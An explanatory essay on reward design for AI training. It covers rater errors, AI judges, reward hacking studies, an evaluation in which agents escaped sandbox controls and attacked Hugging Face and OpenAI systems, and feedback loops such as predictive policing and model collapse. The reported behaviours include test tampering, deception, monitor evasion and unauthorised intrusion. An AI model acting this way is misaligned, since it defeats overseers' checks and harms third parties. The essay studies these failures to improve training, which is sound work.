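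Raters who use AI could do more harm, because their errors may not cancel out. If many of them consult the same chatbot, they will tend to share its mistakes and stylistic biases. Collecting more of these judgements would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Repeating a question wouldn't expose the problem, since a chatbot may well give the same answer twice.

According to Cox, OpenAI bans its contractors from using any AI, including spelling and translation tools. Other contractors check their work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and unusually fast completion. These reviewers may not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell contractors why they are suspected. Contractors who take care to hide their AI use are probably harder to catch this way.

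Higher pay might help, but there is little evidence. An article in the International Business Times, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments, so contractors may well use AI even on fairly well-paid work. Other conditions are poor. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, cites a 2025 study by an American union in which 22 per cent of the data workers surveyed had experienced homelessness, and describes a contractor whose $55-an-hour project ended after two weeks. Someone who expects to lose the job soon has little reason to do it well, though neither article measures how pay or job security affects the quality of ratings.

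An hourly wage also rewards time rather than accuracy. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and error rates were still high, so a bonus can't make up for too little time. A bonus also requires a known right answer. The telephone company could mix in some bills that its auditors have already checked and pay a bonus for judging those correctly, without telling raters which ones they are. For questions of tone or clarity, which have no correct answer, it could pay for a short written reason with each choice and have another person read a sample of the reasons. This costs more per comparison, so the company would have to collect fewer.

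## When can automatic grading replace human feedback?

Automatic grading can replace human raters when the grader reliably separates good outputs from bad ones, even among outputs that training has selected for passing the check. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough, because even if a grader wrongly passes only 2 per cent of bad replies, training will make those replies more common.

### Three kinds of automatic grader

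An exact check compares an output with something already known. For example, a program can look up a customer's balance to check the figure an AI system gave, or a test suite can run the system's code to see whether it gives the right results. These checks produce verifiable rewards.

An AI judge is a language model that scores an output or picks the better of two. It doesn't need a known correct answer, so it can grade an explanation of a part-month charge, but its biases and mistakes affect its grades. Developers can narrow its task by giving it a rubric or a set of written principles. The judge then checks specific points, such as whether the reply states when the discount ends, instead of deciding what makes a good reply.

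Cost is the main reason for using these graders. Suppose the telephone company trains its assistant on 20,000 questions and needs scores for 16 draft replies to each. At one minute per reply, raters would need more than 5,300 hours, and the company would have to pay for that time again in the next round. Some work is also too long for people to grade. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of 10,000 lines of complex code, which no one could realistically review by hand.

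Alibaba's Qwen language-model team compares graders for coding systems in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team wants a grader to be scalable (efficient enough for training), faithful (close to what the user wants) and robust (still accurate when a stronger model is trying to score well). In its view, most graders have only two of these qualities.

| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
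| Test suite | Yes | No, covers a thin layer of what users want | Fairly |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The table overrates experts, who can miss damage on the far side of a 3D model. The team's own results show that it also overrates AI judges.

### Why grading errors matter more on hard tasks

Suppose an exact check passes every correct draft and 2 per cent of wrong ones. The share of rewarded drafts that are wrong then rises sharply as questions get harder.

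| Drafts that are correct | Passing drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0% | 100% |

On easy questions the check is nearly perfect. When the system almost never answers a question correctly, most of the reward goes to wrong answers, and when the question is impossible, all of it does. Training then makes those wrong answers more frequent, so the rate of wrongly accepted answers rises above 2 per cent.

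Impossible tasks are common. The Qwen team builds training tasks from real changes to software projects. Each task has written instructions and a test suite. Some instructions refer to private discussions that the system can't see, and some tests check for things that aren't in the instructions. Tasks that the team's model never solved were much more likely to have these faults than tasks it usually solved.

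The team therefore used an AI judge to inspect the tasks before training. Deciding whether the tests matched the instructions was difficult even for a judge that could see the correct solution, and human annotators disagreed with about a quarter of its positive verdicts. Removing the tasks it rejected still improved results on two public benchmarks, while results on a third benchmark stayed about the same.

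### Judging a web page by using it

Tests can't show whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen team also had an AI judge grade pages that eight models had made for 671 tasks, using a rubric of about 26 items per task. The judge's ranking of the models closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judge model. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of comparisons between two pages. A judge can therefore rank models well over hundreds of tasks and still be a poor guide to which of two outputs to reward.

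This judge saw only the code and screenshots. When the team used judges of this kind in training, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The team then built a version that operates the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and grades recordings of the session. Training with this judge raised test scores without making the code longer and longer. In a separate experiment, the team used the new judge to select the best of four outputs for further training, and the model's score on a human-rated test rose from 78 to 84.

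The telephone company's judge, like its raters, should see whether the assistant really issued a refund that it mentions.

An AI judge can also help a company use human feedback it already has. The Qwen team collected conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its own company, and had a judge label the engineers' reactions in 535,737 exchanges. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the reactions were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and only 3.5 per cent positive, since people who get what they want usually move on to their next request. The judge had to quote evidence for each label and separately record whether a complaint was fair. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks. The judge only interpreted what the engineers wrote, so the standard still came from people.

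### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

An exact check can still measure the wrong thing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, which a program can compute perfectly, but it did not depend on whether the answer was right.

| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
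|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Replies with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model mostly stopped giving answers. The last row is weak evidence that its legal reasoning was unaffected, because the figure is based on about 35 answers and the same measure fell on a smaller set of questions.

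Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and prove that leaving out the answer doesn't lower this kind of reward. They also offer a simpler explanation. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. The model wrote until it reached the limit, and because the answer had to come last, it was cut off. The experiment can't show whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. In either case, the remedy is to reward correct answers, which the researchers could have checked automatically against their answer key.

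They also tested whether a program could spot bad citations by their format. It passed every case name it extracted from the trained model's replies on the smaller set. To find out whether a case exists, a grader has to look it up in a database.

### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one grader may become less trustworthy elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents in its training data, and then training it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training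 on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. The wider effects were much less consistent. In the four worst runs of this kind, the average rate of misbehaviour across several tests was only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent. Most of the increase came from two tests, in which a model could disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. In the colleague test, one model trained on the invented documents misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials.

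Some of that misbehaviour may not come from cheating. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues did not find. Golechha and colleagues used smaller models and a different training process, so their results don't refute the original findings, but they suggest that cheating has wider effects only in some conditions.

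In a larger test in 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments (tasks with their tools and graders) that it knew were hackable, all taken from its real training process. In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers, including systems it had described as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

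The model still behaved well in tests that had no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving, so a company could test such a model in ordinary conversations and find nothing wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. Its misbehaviour was therefore narrower than what MacDiarmid and colleagues reported, which included sabotage. Anthropic chose the environments because they were vulnerable, so the experiment estimates what could happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. It does not show how often normal training produces such a model.

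A model also has to find a cheat before training can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that open models trained with many forms of reinforcement learning learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for cheats. A grader that is safe for a weak model may therefore fail for a stronger model.

### Following the grader instead of the developer

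A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave alike whenever those are the same. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models had learned about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

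The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies tasks they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

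| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model followed the grader in both conditions, and was honest when it had learned that honesty earned reward. The gap between the conditions grew from 16 to 78 points during training, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to its grader. The model also generally became more likely to side with the grader in tests of coding style, which involved choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks.

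Højmark and colleagues also studied an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat. On average, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the unmodified model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the trained model's by 86. These results cover particular coding tasks and do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They still weaken the case for judging a model by its scores, because a model that follows graders should score well whenever it recognises what the grader rewards.

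### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public tracker whose measures include reward hacking. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the lowest reward-hacking rates on the tracker, all between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, gives cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

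Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results. It runs private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker ranks. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The partnership has not obviously helped Nvidia, since iAfrica lists Nvidia's open models among the worst for reward hacking.

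With only 25 scenarios, a difference of a few points means little, but a difference of 50 points is hard to dismiss. However, a newer model may misbehave less in tests either because it is safer or because it recognises that it is being tested, as Financiarul, a Romanian news site, notes in its summary of a Fortune article. In Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning identified the situation as a test in roughly 41 to 51 per cent of cases.

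Reward hacking rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

Nor is there a consistent link between capability and cheating. Rogero reviews several studies:

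- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.
- ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. As *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) explains, its tests contradict its instructions, so a model can pass them all only by breaking a rule.
- SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.
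- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

Part of the explanation may be that cheating requires both an opportunity and a willingness to take it. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, found that earlier models differed in both. A more capable model probably notices more loopholes, but its training affects whether it uses them. The benchmark's results also changed with the task's wording and the available tools, so two studies can easily rank the same models differently. There is clearer evidence that cheating has become more sophisticated. Rogero describes a progression from simulated boats circling for points to cheating through long sequences of deliberate steps.

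Telling a model not to cheat has often had little effect. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models cheated even though they showed that they knew users didn't want it. In the figures Rogero reproduces for one task, the cheating rate was 80 per cent with the original instructions, 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with a request to use only the methods the designer intended.

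### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a grader gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A system that can't solve a task gets 0 if it admits failure and 0 if the grader catches it cheating. If cheating has even a 1 per cent chance of working undetected, it scores 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for admitting failure.

Designers can change this with a penalty c for detected cheating and a credit h for honest failure. If a cheat succeeds with probability p and is otherwise detected, its average reward is

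p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Cheating pays if this is greater than h, which happens when

p > (h + c) / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Credit h | Cheating pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 84% |

If 95 per cent of cheating attempts succeed, a penalty alone would have to be 19 times the reward for success to remove the incentive to cheat. With a credit of half the reward, the penalty would have to be 9 times the reward. Better detection helps more than either a larger penalty or a credit. If only half of cheating attempts succeed, a penalty equal to the reward is enough without any credit.

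If a grader deducts points for suspicious solutions, the deduction has to make the reward for cheating lower than for an honest failure, not just lower than for an honest success. In one training run described in *HACKTRACE* (2026), a solution that passed by cheating kept a reward of 0.56 or 0.66 after the deduction, depending on the detector, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating was therefore still the best choice on problems that no honest solution could pass.

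### The scoring in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to an independent account from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, about 700 agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

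Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors analysed the scoring. According to Financiarul, an agent that could not find the answer received the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. In the formula above, c and h were both zero, so cheating was the better option whenever it had any chance of success.

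Impossible tasks made this worse. According to the newsletter EHO Musings, OpenAI's models had never solved nearly a quarter of the tasks, and METR judged at least 30 per cent impossible by the required method. An honest agent could not score on those tasks. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that the benchmark's designers had expected cheating and built in a way to detect it. But detection can't deter a system if the only consequence of being caught is the same score as an honest failure.

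Knox's explanation also requires that the models had already learned to pursue scores, because the scores in this evaluation were not used to train them. The results from Højmark and colleagues and from Anthropic's 80 environments make this plausible, but neither shows that it caused the July attack. Better scoring in that evaluation might therefore have made little difference unless earlier training had also given the models credit for admitting failure.

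The formula describes which behaviour training will reinforce over many attempts, but it does not imply that a model weighs the odds on each one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model used a forbidden shortcut even when its instructions made detection almost certain. Warning a model in its instructions that it will be caught is a weak substitute for penalising the shortcut during training.

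### Repairing tasks and penalising shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. The Qwen team deleted information about later fixes from its software projects and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. After these repairs, attempts in which the model tampered with the tests succeeded less often than average. But in some attempts the model found an existing solution elsewhere, and 72 per cent of those passed, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts. Repairs tend to cover the cheats developers know about, and Rogero describes several cases in which models looked for another way to cheat after developers had blocked one.

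The team therefore added a monitor that inspected each attempt's full record of commands, files and network use, and reduced the reward for suspected shortcuts. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts, and the team added any new kinds of shortcut to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three coding benchmarks; its first row is the sum of the other two.

| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
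|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a suspected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have chosen the worse model. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the same monitor in training and to count the shortcuts. A new kind of shortcut that the monitor missed would appear in the table as an honest pass. To rule this out, the team would need a check that wasn't used in training, such as people inspecting a random sample of passing attempts.

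Detectors can also penalise honest work by mistake. In the *HACKTRACE* experiment, one detector reduced the reward for honest solutions that passed by an average of 0.6, while another reduced it by about 0.01. The effect of a penalty also depends on what the detector inspects. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning did not stop most of the cheating and led the model to hide its intent. Penalising the model's actions instead avoids training it to write misleading explanations, though it could still teach the model to disguise its actions.

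Heavier penalties can even weaken enforcement. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that gains Ω from cheating and an auditor that earns rewards for catching it. If neither can do better by changing its behaviour, then

share of work audited = Ω / (reward for passing − reward when caught)

share of honest work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

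Suppose a solver gains 0.5 by cheating, while an auditor gains 1 for each catch and loses 0.1 for each audit and 0.2 for each false alarm. If being caught lowers the solver's reward by 1, the auditor checks half the work, and 75 per cent of the work is honest. If being caught lowers it by 5, the auditor checks only a tenth of the work, and the honest share is still 75 per cent. The heavier penalty reduces auditing but not cheating. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 5 would increase the honest share to 94 per cent.

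This balance is not stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds. On programming tests with a small model, their method led to up to 52 per cent fewer wrong answers presented as correct. A company can avoid the problem by fixing its audit rate in advance, because the auditor then can't respond to good behaviour by checking less.

### Credit for admitting failure

Credit for honest failure addresses the fault that Knox identified, but too much of it encourages a system to give up. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I can't solve this" earns h, the system scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above h. With a 30 per cent chance of being right, it should answer if h is 0.2 and decline if h is 0.5. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor, it declined almost every task.

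Developers can make the credit depend on whether the admission is justified. They could include some tasks they know to be impossible and give full reward for recognising them, but only a small credit for giving up on solvable tasks. For example, the telephone company could include bills with a missing tariff and reward the assistant for passing them to a member of staff. It would have to check that the assistant recognises the missing tariff and not another feature those bills happen to share. This remedy has a clear rationale, but there is less evidence for it than for repairs and monitoring.

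### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop cheating from spreading when some of it gets through. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reproduces several such instructions. One is to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" so that researchers can find faults in their environments. In another, the only aim is to pass the grading script.

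The usual explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating reinforces disobedience if its instructions forbid cheating, but reinforces following instructions if they allow it. Developers can then withdraw the permission when they release the model. Rogero reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found the method limited wider misbehaviour better than later training on human feedback did, but that researchers don't fully understand why it works. Højmark and colleagues likewise regard it as a partial remedy, and cite research in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

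Inoculation prompting does not repair the grader. If an AI judge rewards long explanations, telling the billing assistant that it may exploit this could prevent it from becoming deceptive elsewhere, but its explanations would still be too long. The permission may also lead it to exploit the judge more often during training, wasting training that could have taught it to explain bills. Inoculation prompting therefore makes sense as a backup for loopholes that repairs and monitoring have missed.

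### What the telephone company can automate

The company can safely automate the reward for answering questions about account balances if its program compares the balance stated in the reply with the one in the database. A program that only checked whether the right number appeared somewhere in the reply would accept a reply that listed every number on the account.

Explanations need an AI judge with a rubric, and human raters should regularly grade a sample of the replies the judge scores highest, since the model will learn to imitate those. If the raters often disagree with the judge, the company should stop training on the judge's scores until the rubric has been revised. Even a careful rubric may omit what matters in condolences and unusual disputes, so the company should keep training on human judgements for those. It will have far fewer human judgements than AI scores, so it should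 also train on them for fewer steps.

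## What happens when a system changes the data it learns from?

Many deployed systems affect the data that their developers later use to retrain them, whereas checking a reply against a billing database leaves the database unchanged. A deployed system may determine which events anyone observes, change how people behave, or generate text that ends up in a later training set. In each case, retraining on the newest data can repeat an error instead of correcting it.

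### Recording only where the system looks

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends the money, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers on those patrols record the crimes they find, and the software then learns from those records.

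Their simplest model has two districts and one officer. Each day the software picks a district at random, weighted by each district's share of past crime records. Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime and half of all patrols find a crime. District A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because police used to visit A more often. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and find 30 crimes, while 40 go to B and find 20. The totals are now 90 and 60, so A still has 60 per cent of the records and gets the same share of patrols. After another 100 patrols, the totals are 120 and 80. As the records grow, they look like stronger evidence that A has more crime.

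These figures are averages, and actual results will vary by chance. If A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, A's long-run share will probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. If each district starts with a single record, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one district.

If crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent, where allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52 per cent of them to the second district. The drift can be very slow. If each district starts with 50 records and none expire, the model implies that the second district would hold 90 per cent of the records only once there were roughly a trillion in total. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software uses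 only recent records.

The researchers also ran simulations based on Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use implied that the busier of two districts should get 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the model moved towards sending it all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, because people can call the police from anywhere. If reported crimes and those found by patrols have equal weight, the model's formula gives the busier district about 60 per cent of patrols. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

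The proposed correction is to discard more records from places that get more patrols. If A gets 60 per cent of patrols, the software ignores a random 60 per cent of the crimes that officers find there, and 40 per cent of those they find in B. In the first round above, this leaves 12 of A's 30 crimes and 12 of B's 20, which matches the equal crime in the two places. The old imbalance in the data then fades as new records arrive.

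| Patrols so far | A's share of records, uncorrected | A's share of records, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 58.1% |
| 300 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| 1,200 | 60.0% | 52.5% |

The software could instead keep all the records and divide each district's count by its share of patrols. A count of 30 with 60% of patrols and a count of 20 with 40% would both become 50. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952.

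Ensign and colleagues tested the first correction on PredPol, a commercial policing product, in a simulation with the Oakland data. PredPol's predictions fluctuated wildly without the correction and did not settle at the right ratio, but they varied around that ratio once it was applied. However, the correction depends on patrols being equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers in A stop more people per patrol, the corrected records will still overstate A's crime.

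The billing assistant could create a similar gap by passing all difficult questions to staff. The company would never see how the assistant would have answered them, so it couldn't learn when the assistant had become good enough to try.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A system can also change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome.

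Suppose the bank predicts that a certain type of borrower has a probability p of defaulting, and that the true probability then becomes

0.2 + p/2

If the bank starts by predicting 0, 20 per cent of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 0.2, but the higher interest rate raises defaults to 30 per cent. Its next predictions are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, getting closer and closer to 0.4. When the bank predicts 0.4, the true probability is also 0.4, so retraining changes nothing. This is a stable point, meaning the prediction is the best one for the data it produces.

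An optimal point is the prediction with the lowest average error when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. If the error is the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default and 0 for repayment), its average is

(0.2 + p/2) × (1 − p)² + (0.8 − p/2) × p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The error is 0.24 at the stable point but only 0.2 when p is 0, so the optimal point is 0. Predicting that nobody will default is wrong for a fifth of borrowers. But it keeps interest rates low, so fewer people default and the outcomes are easier to predict.

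The optimal point also suits the borrowers here, but only by coincidence. Suppose the same formula gives students' chances of passing a course, because teachers spend more time on those with high predictions. The error is again lowest when p is 0, but then only 20 per cent pass. A prediction of 1 would be less accurate, but 70 per cent would pass. A school that cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the prediction that led to the fewest students passing.

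*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable point can have the highest error of any prediction. For example, suppose the true probability of an outcome is 0.2 + 0.6p when the model predicts p. Retraining settles at p = 0.5, where the average squared error is 0.25. Every other prediction has a lower error, with a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0 and p = 1.

Retraining settles in these examples because the outcome moves less than the prediction does. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.5 in the first example and by 0.6 in the second. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the general rule for this kind of repeated update, which is that it settles if the outcome always changes by less than a fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the prediction. For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that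 retraining settles if

ε < γ / β

ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The error must curve upwards by at least γ around its lowest point, and β limits how fast its slope can change. With one prediction and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is again that ε is below 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

Suppose a route app predicts the chance of a jam on a road. Drivers avoid the road if the chance is 50 per cent or higher, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, so drivers return and the road jams. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 1 (a jam) and 0 (a clear road), and this never ends because drivers' response to each prediction makes it wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with the same pattern, in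 which a constant prediction of 0.5 has the lowest error.

The telephone company could fall into this pattern if it predicted which customers would call back and sent them a written explanation. If the explanations worked, those customers would not call. A model trained on the new records might then rate them as unlikely to call, and the company would stop sending the explanations that had kept them from calling.

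### Changing what people want

When a system's score depends on users' reactions, it may be able to raise the score by changing the users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. After a while, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits, and she could end up sincerely satisfied with a result that would once have horrified her.

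In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings total 0 after two items and +100 after three. A system that adds up his ratings over three or more items therefore does best by converting him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have this kind of target.

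The obvious remedy is to decide whose judgement counts, but each choice has problems.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more items ahead | Ignores the wishes he started with |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it shows only one item | Gives the system every reason to manipulate him |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic | Keeps him a believer if he starts as one, even if he later changes his mind |
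| Every possible Bob, who must all find the result at least as good as having no system | Does nothing | Rules out useful influence whenever they disagree |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find faults in all of them. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, Bob might hate his first exercise class and later be glad that someone persuaded him to go. Tutoring systems and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, so a ban on influence would defeat their purpose.

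Planning only one step ahead, as MONA does, would stop the system from converting Bob, because the first item scores −100. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gains attention immediately but loses trust later. A system that ignores later rewards has more incentive to use it.

A company could try to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past choices to predict these changes and tested it on simulated users. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed the users' preferences towards the same point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less.

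The researchers then penalised a recommender for moving users' preferences away from where random recommendations would have led them. On their measure of unwanted change, the short-term recommender did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one, and the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-term one. The simulation does not show how much real recommenders change people, which the researchers said nobody had yet measured. The penalty may also discourage harmless changes, such as a user finding a new hobby.

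### Goblins in ChatGPT

Language models can also change their own training data directly, because developers train them on some of their output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced this to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions.

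OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Although this reward applied only when the model had Nerdy instructions, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. In OpenAI's account, some of the playful outputs that earned rewards contained goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used model outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and this strengthened the habit.

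In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of goblin mentions. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

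The account does not show how much of the rise came from reused outputs and how much came from a rewarded habit spreading within a single model. Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to search for. A slight tendency to flatter users could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not reveal it.

### Model collapse

The goblins became more common because a reward favoured them. Even without a reward, training models on model outputs can reduce the variety of what they produce. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this process, called model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. Rare cases vanish first, and later outputs may become nearly identical.

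Suppose one billing question in 100 concerns a customer who has died. If a new model learns only from 100 questions written by the old model, the chance that none of them concerns a customer who has died is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a model that exactly reproduced its training data would never write such a question, and neither would any later model trained only on its output.

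Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training each generation of a language model on text produced by the previous one, using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. When later generations saw none of the original data, their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

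Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier studies replaced the old data with each new generation, whereas developers usually add to what they have. They compared the two approaches in a simple linear model. If the first generation has an error of 1, the error after n generations is

replacing data: n

adding to data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

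The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By the tenth generation, the newest batch is only a tenth of the data, so its random errors have much less influence.

| Generation | Error, replacing data | Error, adding to data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
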